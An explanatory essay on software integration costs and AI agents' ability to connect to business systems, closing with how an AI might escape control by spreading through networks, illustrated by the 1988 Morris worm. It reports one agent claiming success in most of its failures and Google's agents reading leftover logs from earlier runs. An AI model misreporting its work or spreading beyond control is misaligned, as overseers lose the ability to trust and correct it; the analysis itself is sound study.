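A team of six has 15 communication channels between pairs of people, and a team of 60 has 1,770, so ten times the staff means 118 times as many channels. If each channel took half an hour a week, each person would spend two and a half hours a week talking to colleagues on the small team and nearly 30 hours on the large one.

New people also need training from the people already doing the work. Brooks gives the example of three people with a four-month job who reach the first of four milestones a month late. Their manager adds two more people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so three person-months go to training that wasn't in the plan, and the product comes out as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law.

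Companies avoid most communication channels by dividing people into groups. If 60 people work in ten teams of six and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 150 channels inside the teams and 45 between the leaders, or 195 in all. Brooks thought this worked only up to a point, because people who need to talk aren't always in the same branch of the organisation. The OS/360 team tried to keep everyone informed with a shared workbook of all the project's documents. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and the daily changes ran to about 150 pages.

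OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks worked out how long ten excellent programmers would have needed, assuming generously that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre one and that the small team gained another factor of seven from having less to discuss:

5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years

By then the product might have been obsolete. If AI made those ten people another ten times as productive, they would finish in about a year.

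An AI working alone would have no colleagues to talk to, so one might expect this whole problem to disappear. But some of Brooks's figures come from programmers who worked alone, and a program half the size took them less than a quarter of the time. He concluded that effort grows faster than size even when a programmer communicates only with his own memory. For larger projects, he cites a study that found:

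effort = constant × (number of instructions)^1.5

By this formula, which has an exponent of 1.5, ten times as much code takes about 32 times as much work. With an exponent of 1.1, it would take only about 13 times as much. Kansas State University's *Software Project Management* describes a widely used 1981 cost model, by Barry Boehm, in which effort is also a power of program size.

Data from nine large IBM systems suggest that interactions drive the exponent up. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions, 5,000 on those with some and 1,500 on those with many. Some of these interactions were between programmers and others were between parts of the system, and the figures don't separate the two. Brooks likewise couldn't tell from Bell Labs figures whether some programs had taken more people because they were complicated, or had become complicated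 because more people worked on them. If interactions between programmers were the main cause, a single very fast AI would avoid most of the extra work.

### Counting the connections

Shared standards, which already exist for AI, reduce the number of connectors needed between AI systems and tools. If ten AI systems each need to work with 200 tools, and every combination needs its own connector, developers have to build 10 × 200 = 2,000 connectors. If all of them share one standard, each AI and each tool needs a single adapter, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210. The difference grows with the number of AI systems, since an eleventh needs 200 more connectors without a standard but only one more adapter with it.

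A standard lets an AI reach the tools but doesn't stop the tools from affecting one another. Wentworth (2020), in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, retells a story from the design writer Don Norman about a fridge with one dial for the freezer and one for the fresh food. The fridge had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air. Each dial changed the temperature in both compartments, so Norman couldn't set either dial correctly by itself.

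With two dials there is only one pair to worry about. With 200 tools there are 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, and connecting one more tool adds one connection but 200 new pairs. In the billing example, an AI might correct a customer's address in the sales database. The new address changes the tax rate, so the next invoice no longer matches the order, and the customer's purchasing website rejects it. Testing each connection separately would not have revealed the problem, because every connection worked as it should.

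To see how much this matters, here is an illustrative calculation with invented figures. Say each connection takes 0.2 person-years, or about ten weeks, and each pair of tools that might affect each other takes 0.001 person-years, or about two hours of checking. Then:

person-years = 0.2 × *n* + 0.001 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

| Connections | Making them | Checking every pair | Total person-years | Total if each tool affects only ten others |
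|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 205 |

When every pair needs checking, going from 200 connections to 1,000 multiplies the work by nearly 12. Six people would need ten years for 200 connections and 117 years for 1,000. If AI made all of this work ten times faster, 1,000 connections would still take them nearly 12 years. A hundredfold speedup would cut that to about 14 months.

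On these figures, handling pairs of tools costs less than connecting the tools until there are about 400 of them. This mechanism would therefore hardly hinder a team that needs only 50 connections. Anyone who relies on it to keep AI under control has to show that a dangerous system needs hundreds of connections.

The last column shows how much the cost depends on assuming that every tool can affect every other. Most can't; the firm's door locks, for example, have no effect on its tax returns. If each tool affects only ten others, however many tools there are, the number of pairs is 5 × *n* and the cost grows in proportion to the number of connections.

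### Long chains of steps

More connections also mean that jobs run through more steps, and small risks of failure compound, as in the half-life model of long jobs. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step job correctly 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. A firm that sends 2,000 invoices a month through a 20-step billing process with that reliability would send about 360 wrong ones. To get 99% of the 100-step jobs right, the AI would need to be 99.99% reliable at each step.

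The table's figure of 0.2 person-years per connection therefore looks optimistic for large systems. A connection that is reliable enough for a short job needs more testing before it can be one link in a chain of a hundred, so the work needed for each connection may increase as the system grows.

Catching mistakes helps a lot, though. Suppose the AI notices every failed step and tries it once more. Only one step in 10,000 then fails twice, and 99% of 100-step jobs succeed. If it notices nine failures out of ten, about 90% of the jobs succeed. Most of the remaining errors are failures it didn't notice, so for long jobs, improving an AI's ability to spot its mistakes can help more than making it somewhat more accurate. Retrying doesn't help when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, as it would if the salesperson never wrote the discount down.

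A large project also may not divide into separate steps at all. Newman (2025), in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, compares two of his own projects. In 2005 he and two friends built Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole program in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for searching logs from large web applications, took dozens of engineers ten years, or about 100 person-years. It ran across thousands of servers, and fixing faults one at a time would have been endless, so the engineers had to spot patterns and find changes that would each remove a whole class of faults. Newman thinks the habits that worked for Writely would have hindered the work on Scalyr.

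He also points out that someone who finishes one piece of a project has usually learned something about the rest. Twenty small lessons may add up to a reason to change the whole design. If a separate AI agent does each piece and then forgets it, nobody combines these lessons.

Newman used this to argue that AI would take a long time to automate software engineering. In late 2025 he started from tasks that took a person two hours and counted about 16 doublings up to a project of 100 person-years. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach projects of that size in about 2035 and take a few more years to do them reliably. Models have since passed the two-hour mark, but starting from a full working day removes only two of the doublings. The estimate depends much more on how long each doubling takes, and on whether someone who can run a project of one person-year can also run one of 100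 person-years. Newman's experience suggests not, but he is one engineer comparing two projects, and he did learn to run the larger one.

One reader who works on language models replied that research projects in AI companies usually last three or four months, rarely more than nine, and that even the famous ones are easy to split into parts. If so, AI could automate AI research well before it could build something like Scalyr.

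### What keeps the growth down

Programmers usually stop the parts of a system from interfering with each other through modular design. They divide the system into modules that each depend on only a few stated facts about their neighbours. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should not even see the inside of modules other than their own. Brooks agreed that this was sound design but called depending on it completely "a recipe for disaster", because it works only if somebody has defined every interface perfectly. In the table above, good modules move a project from the fourth column towards the fifth.

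Outside contributors help in a different way, by doing some of the work themselves. At 0.2 person-years each, 2,000 separate connectors would take 400 person-years and 210 standard adapters would take 42. If the owner of each tool writes its adapter, the developers of any one AI have to write only their own, which is about ten weeks of work for one person. The other 40 person-years of work, on the tools, are spread across 200 organisations. A small team could therefore end up with a very well-connected AI, provided that outsiders want to connect to it or have already adapted their tools for another AI.

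Standards work only when people follow them. A software engineer at a clinical research company, commenting on Constantin (2024), *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, describes doctors who insist on recording that a patient stopped treatment because of an "Investigator Decision". The regulator accepts only the standard term, "Physician Decision", so somebody has to convert these entries afterwards. The engineer says that failing to settle the terms at the start of a trial can add thousands of hours of work at the end. Another commenter spent 18 months at a hedge fund that bought tidy, standardised financial data from specialist suppliers, and still spent a lot of time cleaning it.

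### What pushes it up

Connections also need maintenance. Brooks reports that maintaining a widely used program typically cost 40% or more of what it had cost to develop, and that the cost rose with the number of users, because more users find more faults. Each repair also had a 20% to 50% chance of introducing a new fault, which needed its own repair. At 20%, fixing one fault and any that its repairs introduce takes an average of 1.25 repairs, and at 50% it takes two. As the chance approaches 100%, the number of repairs grows without limit. Similarly, a study Brooks cites found that the number of modules in a large operating system rose steadily from one version to the next, while the number that each new version affected rose exponentially.

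Upkeep can stop a small team from adding connections even if the connections never interfere with each other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each connection takes 0.2 person-years to make and a tenth of that every year to keep working. Six people start out making 30 connections a year, but they slow down as upkeep takes more of their time. After ten years they would have about 190 connections, and at 300 upkeep would take all their time. Any team of fixed size has such a limit unless connections need no upkeep or somebody else does it.

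The machine-learning systems of the 2010s were especially hard to maintain. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues reported from their experience at Google that such systems were fairly quick and cheap to build and deploy but difficult and expensive to maintain. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the part that learns. Even if the learning part took no work, developers would still have to write and maintain the other 95% of the code.

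The same engineers had a rule for these systems, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes all its inputs together, so a change in one can alter the weight it gives to the others. The engineers describe a company that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions go wrong for no obvious reason. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling the people who run it, and then nobody knows how many interacting pairs there are. Sculley and colleagues cite one case in which obsolete experimental code apparently caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose $465 million in 45 minutes.

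The 95% figure is an estimate of glue code's share of the code, which isn't the same as its share of the work. Glue code is mostly routine, and AI agents now write routine code quickly. The engineers recommended putting a common interface around each package so that the glue could be reused. A modern general model also replaces many of the separate models that such a company would once have had to connect. The hidden dependencies seem more likely to last, because developers can't write tests for connections they don't know about.

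### One data source after another

Sarah Constantin worked in 2016 and 2017 at Palantir, a company that gathers its customers' data into one place. In Constantin's experience, getting permission to use data and cleaning it both take an enormous amount of effort, but that effort grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data and the number of sources. This suggests that interactions don't usually make the effort explode, since people who integrate systems for a living should have noticed if they did.

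Much of a factory's data isn't in a usable form. Each machine in a chip plant may keep its own records, which the team at the next machine can't see. One large aircraft manufacturer reportedly kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. Owners are also reluctant to let outsiders see their data. Constantin found that selling a large company millions of dollars' worth of software could be easier than getting the data needed to deliver it. One company made would-be suppliers spend over $1 million on a secure room before it would agree to buy anything. At least a third of Palantir's staff went to customers' sites to set up the software, teach people to use it and negotiate for access. Setting up a new customer on big business software often takes a year or more.

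Only part of cleaning the data is easier to automate. If two columns of sensor readings are identical, they might be copies of one sensor's output, in which case it is safe to delete one. Or they might come from two sensors that agreed only because somebody had switched off the setting that makes them differ. Constantin points out that you can't tell which from the data, so somebody has to ask a person who knows the machine.

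Constantin tried using chatbots to clean data in 2024 and found it slower than writing a script. That result is out of date, and one commenter expected even the AI of that time to speed up data integration by orders of magnitude. Another objected that a very capable AI wouldn't need to go through existing companies, because it could learn from published research, run its own experiments with robots and build what it needed. Constantin agreed that this was "potentially the whole game" if AI could do its own experiments, and expected AI to be able to do simple laboratory work, such as moving liquids and photographing the results, within a few years.

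Costs that grow in proportion to the number of customers are still a serious problem for a small team. At one person-year per customer, a thousand customers need a thousand person-years. A company can handle this by hiring at the same rate, as Palantir did, but that would not work if each new customer made all the earlier ones more expensive to serve. Customers are separate organisations, so their systems seldom interfere with one another, and most interference is between systems within a single firm.

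Connections also differ in difficulty, which a simple count misses. Wentworth argues that the cost of each one depends on how badly the two sides fit together. Petrol is easy to buy because buyer and seller mean the same thing by a litre. Tax law is organised so differently from the way most people think about their money that they pay accountants to translate, and Wentworth sees lawyers, lobbyists and programmers as similar translators. He once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. They argued for half an hour before it turned out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down.

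Wentworth thinks the real world seems so full of exceptions because of this same mismatch between a program's categories and the way things really are. A customer who pays half of a bill is an exception only to a program that treats every invoice as either paid or unpaid. An AI with common sense would meet far fewer exceptions, so each connection could take much less work, even if the number of pairs stayed the same.

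### Self-driving cars

The longest record of how much work rare cases can require comes from driving. In July 1995 two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, about 98% of the way. They had developed the steering program only a few months earlier, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), although the university had been working on self-driving vehicles for a decade. Jochem recalled that basically two groups in the world were doing this, theirs and one in Germany. Anyone judging by the percentage would have thought that a tiny team had almost solved self-driving.

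The computer did only part of the job, however, and the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The program found the middle of the lane from video of features such as lane markings and ruts, and it could lose its way on newly laid roads without markings, in shadows or when the sun was low. Pomerleau recalled predicting at the time that full self-driving was 10 to 20 years away. Twenty years later, a car from the parts supplier Delphi did 99% of its own driving on a 3,400-mile trip across the country, and Pomerleau thought people would have to wait another five or ten years to buy one.

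Large companies built today's robotaxi services. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in October 2026. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) also reports that the company had just borrowed $5 billion, on top of $16 billion raised from investors. At $300,000 per person-year, that $21 billion would pay for 70,000 person-years, though a good part of it will go on cars. In September 2026 Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California, a record for the state.

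People still help the cars when they get stuck. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a car, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, at which a trip as long as the one in 1995 would involve about 14. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, so the number of assisted stops grew in proportion to the distance driven. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists remote operators among the things the company needs in order to expand.

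It took more than 30 years and many billions of dollars to get from a car that did 98% of the steering on one trip to a driverless service in some cities. That is strong evidence that a good demonstration doesn't mean the product is nearly finished. But integration doesn't explain the whole delay, because developers spent a good part of that time waiting for technology that nobody had invented yet. In 1995 there were no detailed computerised road maps, and civilians could get only approximate positions from satellites. The learning methods behind today's AI came much later.

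Expansion has also become much faster now that the system works. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. In August 2026 California approved an expansion of the area in Waymo's filings from five counties to 18, although Waymo said it would open them gradually. Each new car costs money and needs some remote help, but nobody has to solve driving again for it. The expensive part was making one system reliable in every situation it might meet, which has little to do with the number of connections.

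Cars needed that reliability because a mistake can kill someone and regulators wouldn't have allowed the service without it. A firm can use an AI that gets 98% of its invoices right, as long as somebody fixes the rest. A person using AI to break into computers needs even less reliability, since they usually lose very little when an attempt fails and only one has to succeed.

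## How well AI systems now connect themselves to other systems

Most of the evidence about integration costs comes from people who did the work by hand, from Brooks's programmers in the 1960s to Constantin's colleagues at Palantir. AI agents can now do part of this work. They can connect to another system by using the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, by calling tools through a shared standard, or by writing the connecting code themselves.

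### Using the screen

Some of the customers in the billing example accept invoices only through their own websites. An AI can use such a site much as a clerk would, through the interface already built for people, so nobody has to build a connector. A program sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a certain spot or some text to type. The program carries out the action and sends a new picture, repeating this until the model indicates that the task is finished.

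Somebody still has to open an account for the AI, decide what it may submit, and deal with the security code the site sends to a phone. Someone also has to tell the AI how the firm handles disputed orders, because that information isn't on the website.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) is the standard test of how well models operate other software. It gave models 369 tasks on a virtual machine, using ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email program. A script then checked the files and settings to see whether each attempt had succeeded. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. On tasks that involved several programs, the best model's success rate was 6.57%. Models often clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action.

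The team corrected faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using the screen alone, and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%. Both scores are higher than the human score from 2024, although the people tested then took the uncorrected version. Basic screen use is nearly solved, but a typical task in the test takes a person only about two minutes.

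*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, read the amount off messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find an employee number in an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. In June 2026 the best model earned 54.8% of the available points but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. It could use the software well enough, but it forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when it should have asked, and skipped checks.

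Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, as earning 77.9% of the points and fully completing 41.7% of the tasks, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. The gap matters to a firm because a person still has to find the errors in an expense claim that is only partly right.

On Steel.dev's list, an agent from Simular completes 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or roughly $56 per completed task. A person who takes 1.6 hours per task would cost the same at about $35 an hour, but a firm using the agent would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had worked.

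### Calling tools through a standard

Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program accepts from another. Every company's API has its own commands and formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI systems a common way to use these APIs. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025.

The owner of a tool runs a small program called an MCP server. When an AI application connects, the server sends a list of its commands, each with a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model reads the list, picks a command such as "create invoice", and fills in the customer and the amount. The server passes the request to the accounting software and returns the result. Any AI that follows the MCP standard can use the same server, so developers need far fewer connectors.

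The tool's owner still has to write the server, choose which commands it offers, and update it when the software changes. The firm has to decide which AI gets access to what. The standard specifies the format of a request but not what the words mean. If "closed" means paid in one database and abandoned in another, an AI could use both correctly and still send reminders to the wrong customers.

A lot of business software is also private. Zapier, a company that sells connections between business applications, counts more than 9,000 ready-made app integrations and more than 140,000 that large companies have built for their internal systems. A software vendor can write one MCP server for all its customers, but no outsider will write one for a stock-control program that only one company uses.

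Tests of tool use can also start after the connections are made. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) describes one, Toolathlon-GYM, in which the test software sets up the MCP servers and service connections before the agent begins. Its scores measure how well an AI uses connections, not how much work it takes to make them.

### Work across several business applications

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test built by two of Zapier's staff, comes closer to the billing example. It simulates 47 business applications with about 500 API commands in total. In a typical task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and report what it did in a Slack channel. It must search for the right commands, and it gets no credit for a task unless everything ends up correct.

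In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, about four times the best score in April.

| Test | Typical task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | two minutes at a computer | 12% (April 2024) | 86% (August 2026, corrected tasks) |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks only | 1.6 hours at a computer | 21% (June 2026) | 42% (September 2026, modified tasks and grading) |
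| AutomationBench | one job across several business applications | 10% (April 2026) | 41% (September 2026) |

In a side experiment to check that the tasks were possible, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints for each one, saying which commands to call and giving clues about the inputs, but never the actual values. With the hints, even small models scored around 80% to 100%. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 1.5% without hints. This is the most useful result for the argument about integration, because most of what Haiku lacked was knowledge of where things were and what to do with them, which a person who knew the task could write down.

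Better connectors helped much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% with the raw APIs, 12.8% with Zapier's simplified versions of the commands, and 14.3% when it got only the tools the task required. If real firms are similar, an AI that can reach every system through a perfect standard will still fail at most hard jobs until somebody explains how the firm works or the AI gets good enough at finding out for itself. The jump to 41.4% suggests that models are getting better at this.

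The agents also judged their own work poorly. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures. Assuming it also reported every real success, it claimed success in about 75 of every 100 attempts, and only 10 of those claims were true. A firm could not have used the agent's reports to decide which jobs to check.

These scores understate how well AI would do at ordinary office work, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder whenever models found them easy. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Haiku scored 97%. Scores also depend on how tasks are graded. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a version that gives credit for each objective, Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of objectives but scores 79.3% once rule violations count against it.

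### Writing the connecting code

An AI can also write a connector, a program that moves data between two systems. A coding agent reads the documentation for both APIs, writes the program, runs it on sample records and uses the error messages to fix its mistakes. The finished program can run every night without the AI, which is cheaper and more predictable than paying for a model to look at screens. If either system changes, the program may break, and the agent then has to repair it.

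People still supply the passwords and sample data, specify what a correct result looks like, and decide when to give the new code access to the real ledger.

The coding itself has become very cheap when the task is clear. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs at a total cost of $75, or about $1.30 per success, and the median run took 5.4 minutes.

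The same model did much worse on real companies' software. Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which consists of ten tasks from private code licensed from businesses, including work on billing, tax and moving customers to a new system. The tasks may be bigger, so company-specific rules may not explain the whole gap, but Specific Labs names those rules as one of the difficulties. Unclear boundaries caused trouble even in the Rails tests, where one task, deleting a user's account without a clear statement of where the deletion should stop, succeeded in only 8 of 24 runs (Ruby on Rails, 2026).

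Migration, or moving a company's data or programs from one system to another, is probably the kind of coding closest to integration. On OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model helped the company's engineers finish migrations that would not otherwise have been feasible, but it doesn't give the hours saved.

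Fast coding still leaves people to work out what to build and agree on it, as an example quoted by Willison (2026) shows. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, described a problem to Anthropic's coding agent in three paragraphs and within an hour had a toy version of what Google's engineers had built over the previous year. Dogan said the engineers had several options and hadn't all agreed on one. Dogan had spent a year learning what those options were before describing the problem to the agent.

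### An operating system for $917

Google (2026) reported a much bigger example in May, in which 93 AI agents built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt. The agents made 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost $916.92, and the resulting system could run a version of the game Doom. If agents can build an operating system for less than $1,000, they should be able to connect a billing program easily.

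Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt, by Google's account, ran to many thousands of lines. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work people had done in advance. Google also didn't define what counted as human intervention or say how many attempts preceded the successful one. Simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, and Google didn't check whether the agents had copied any of them.

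The thousands of lines mentioned in Google's post seem to be the instructions that organise the agents, not the request to build an operating system. Those instructions set up a manager that never writes code, workers that do, reviewers, and an auditor that looks for cheating. Google needed the auditor because the first version came together suspiciously fast, and the agents turned out to have been reading conversations left over from earlier runs.

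This reading weakens the criticism but doesn't remove it. If the lines had described the operating system, people would have to write thousands more for every new project. A company has to write instructions for organising agents only once, and Google says it used agents in the same way to build a photo editor and a messaging app. It also put the arrangement on sale as a preview. But the $916.92 covers only the model's use in one run, not the work of the engineers who wrote the instructions, watched earlier runs fail and fixed the arrangement.

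Rabanser and colleagues still think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of tasks without getting stuck. In another case, Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had agents work on a web browser for a week in January without human help. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works".

Both projects are better evidence about coding than about integration. A new operating system doesn't have to fit a customer's old database, and no auditor has to approve it. Google's system lacked security features such as sandboxing, which keeps programs from interfering with each other, and a crash would have interrupted only a game of Doom. The agents could also learn from public standards and many earlier examples, whereas a firm's discount rules may exist only in its sales staff's emails.

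### What the tests leave out

The agent doesn't have to log in to the simulated applications in AutomationBench. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of email, banking and business websites, partly because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. These choices make the tests fair and repeatable but also remove work that a firm would have to do.

A model may also be able to do far more than it is permitted to do. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who thinks it is reasonable to call GPT-6 Astra the first AGI and that the ability to use a computer may mark the start of the AGI era. But at launch, OpenAI left the model switched off for its enterprise customers until each company's administrator enabled it.

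Rules are easier to find in the tests than in many firms. Agents in AutomationBench are told to consult the policy documents, and in OSWorld 2.0 a simulated user answers questions from a fixed set of facts. A real employee may be unavailable, or may not know that a rule in the manual no longer applies.

When an AI system makes a mistake in a test, researchers reset the machine and try again, but a firm that pays the wrong supplier has to get the money back.

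In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on their research group's own daily work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards the group applies to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier test, one of the group's researchers had tried to automate his own job, and AI had failed every task. The models have clearly improved since then, but staff still have to supply the remaining third. When the next versions came out, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

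### What businesses report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. Later that year the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and about 18% of firms answered yes by the end of 2025, though much of that increase came from the new wording.

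These surveys measure use, which can happen without integration. A firm counts as a user whether one employee pastes customers' letters into a chatbot or an AI runs its whole billing department. The figures therefore can't show whether integration has become cheaper, although they do show that by 2025 most American firms had not started using even a chatbot.

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study from MIT's NANDA project, reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. It found that 60% of organisations had considered AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. The study counted use as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

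Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. Newspapers reported the result as 95% of AI pilots failing, but most of that 95% never ran a pilot. The sample was small and not random, the definition of success relied on people's impressions, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The study also found that 40% of organisations had deployed a general chatbot, which needs little integration, compared with 5% for tools built for one task. We would expect this difference if integration was the hard part, though tools for one task may also be less useful.

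The same study found that projects with an outside partner succeeded about twice as often as those that firms built alone. AI companies also seem to have concluded that outside partners help.

### Engineers at the customer's site

AI companies have adopted Palantir's practice of sending engineers, called "forward-deployed engineers", to work inside customers' offices. These engineers find out how the customer works, negotiate for data, connect the model and stay until it is useful. OpenAI set up such a team in 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that monthly job advertisements for the role grew more than 800% between January and September that year, from a low base.

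OpenAI and Anthropic hire expensive engineers to do integration work, which is good evidence that it still needs people. Both companies get their own best models at cost, often before anyone else, and employ some of the world's most skilled users of them. If the models could do the whole job, the companies would have little reason to hire the engineers.

The need for engineers to connect models to customers' systems could still be temporary. An engineer who connects a model to ten hospitals learns which problems recur and can build the solutions into a product, so the eleventh hospital may need much less help. The engineers also see where the model fails, so its developers can train the next one to do better. Some of the hiring is unrelated to integration costs, since a customer with an engineer on site is less likely to switch to a competitor.

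The number of integration engineers can rise even while each customer needs fewer of them. Suppose a typical integration falls from 12 person-months to 3 because AI does most of the work, and the number of customers grows from 100 to 800 because the service is now affordable. The total rises from 1,200 person-months to 2,400. Job advertisements would show demand for engineers doubling, even though each integration took three quarters less labor. Person-months per customer is a better measure of how much integration work AI has taken over, but AI companies seldom publish it.

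### Which costs have fallen

Writing code is the part of integration that AI has sped up the most. OpenAI built a new product with code written entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have. This is a company's estimate about its own tool, and estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so a tenfold saving is believable for a new product that didn't have to fit older systems, but it doesn't measure the time saved on integration.

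Even if it applied, the total time would fall by much less. Say half of the 24 person-months in the earlier billing example goes on writing code and half on getting permissions, finding out the rules and checking results. If the code takes a tenth of the time and the rest stays the same, the job takes 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 person-months, or 45% less. It would still take 12 if the code took no time at all. OpenAI found much the same limit in its own project, where the only truly scarce resource was people's time and attention.

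AI has also made some connectors unnecessary. A model that can use a website through the screen doesn't need an API, and models are getting faster at this. GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For jobs like submitting an invoice through a customer's website, a new connection may need almost no engineering, though it still requires an account, instructions and checking.

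Finding out how a firm works is also getting easier, judging by the AutomationBench scores, but only where somebody has written the rules down. There is no comparable measurement of the effort needed to learn unwritten rules, or of the weeks a firm spends deciding whether to grant access, and these tests provide no evidence that either has fallen much.

Replacing the model in a system that is already connected has become very quick, since the new model uses the old one's accounts and connectors. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a research executive at Cognition said the company was building the model into its agent Devin on launch day. This is limited evidence, because Cognition had tested the model beforehand and the statement comes from an advertisement.

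## Whether a system needs many connections to become hard to control

Slow approvals and unwritten rules hold back even an AI that a firm wants to use. They protect the rest of us only if an AI has to go through that kind of integration many times before it becomes hard to control, and it might not have to. An AI could spread by itself through an existing network, strangers could copy it and connect it to their own systems, or people could come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive. Only dependence requires the slow, careful work that Brooks and Constantin describe.

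### Spreading through an existing network

On 2 November 1988, a program written by one graduate student, Robert Morris, began copying itself between computers on the Internet, then mainly a research network. It travelled along links that already joined about 60,000 large computers and needed no help from their users (Harvard Crimson, 1988). GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an official US report, states that it "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 of them, about a tenth of the network, within hours. It was the first program of its kind to spread over networks on its own.

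At ten weeks of work each, 6,000 connections would have taken 1,200 person-years. Morris avoided nearly all of that work because so many of the computers had the same two software flaws or careless password rules. Other people had also paid for the network, including universities, which by one official's estimate had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their local and regional parts of it. So the number of machines a program reaches may depend little on how many connections its author had to build.

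The Internet consisted of more than 500 separately run networks with nobody in charge of the whole, and GAO found that they had trouble warning each other and distributing repairs. Even so, experts, mostly at universities, cleared the program from most sites within two days. It apparently did no permanent damage, although GAO thought that it could have done a great deal with a few changes.

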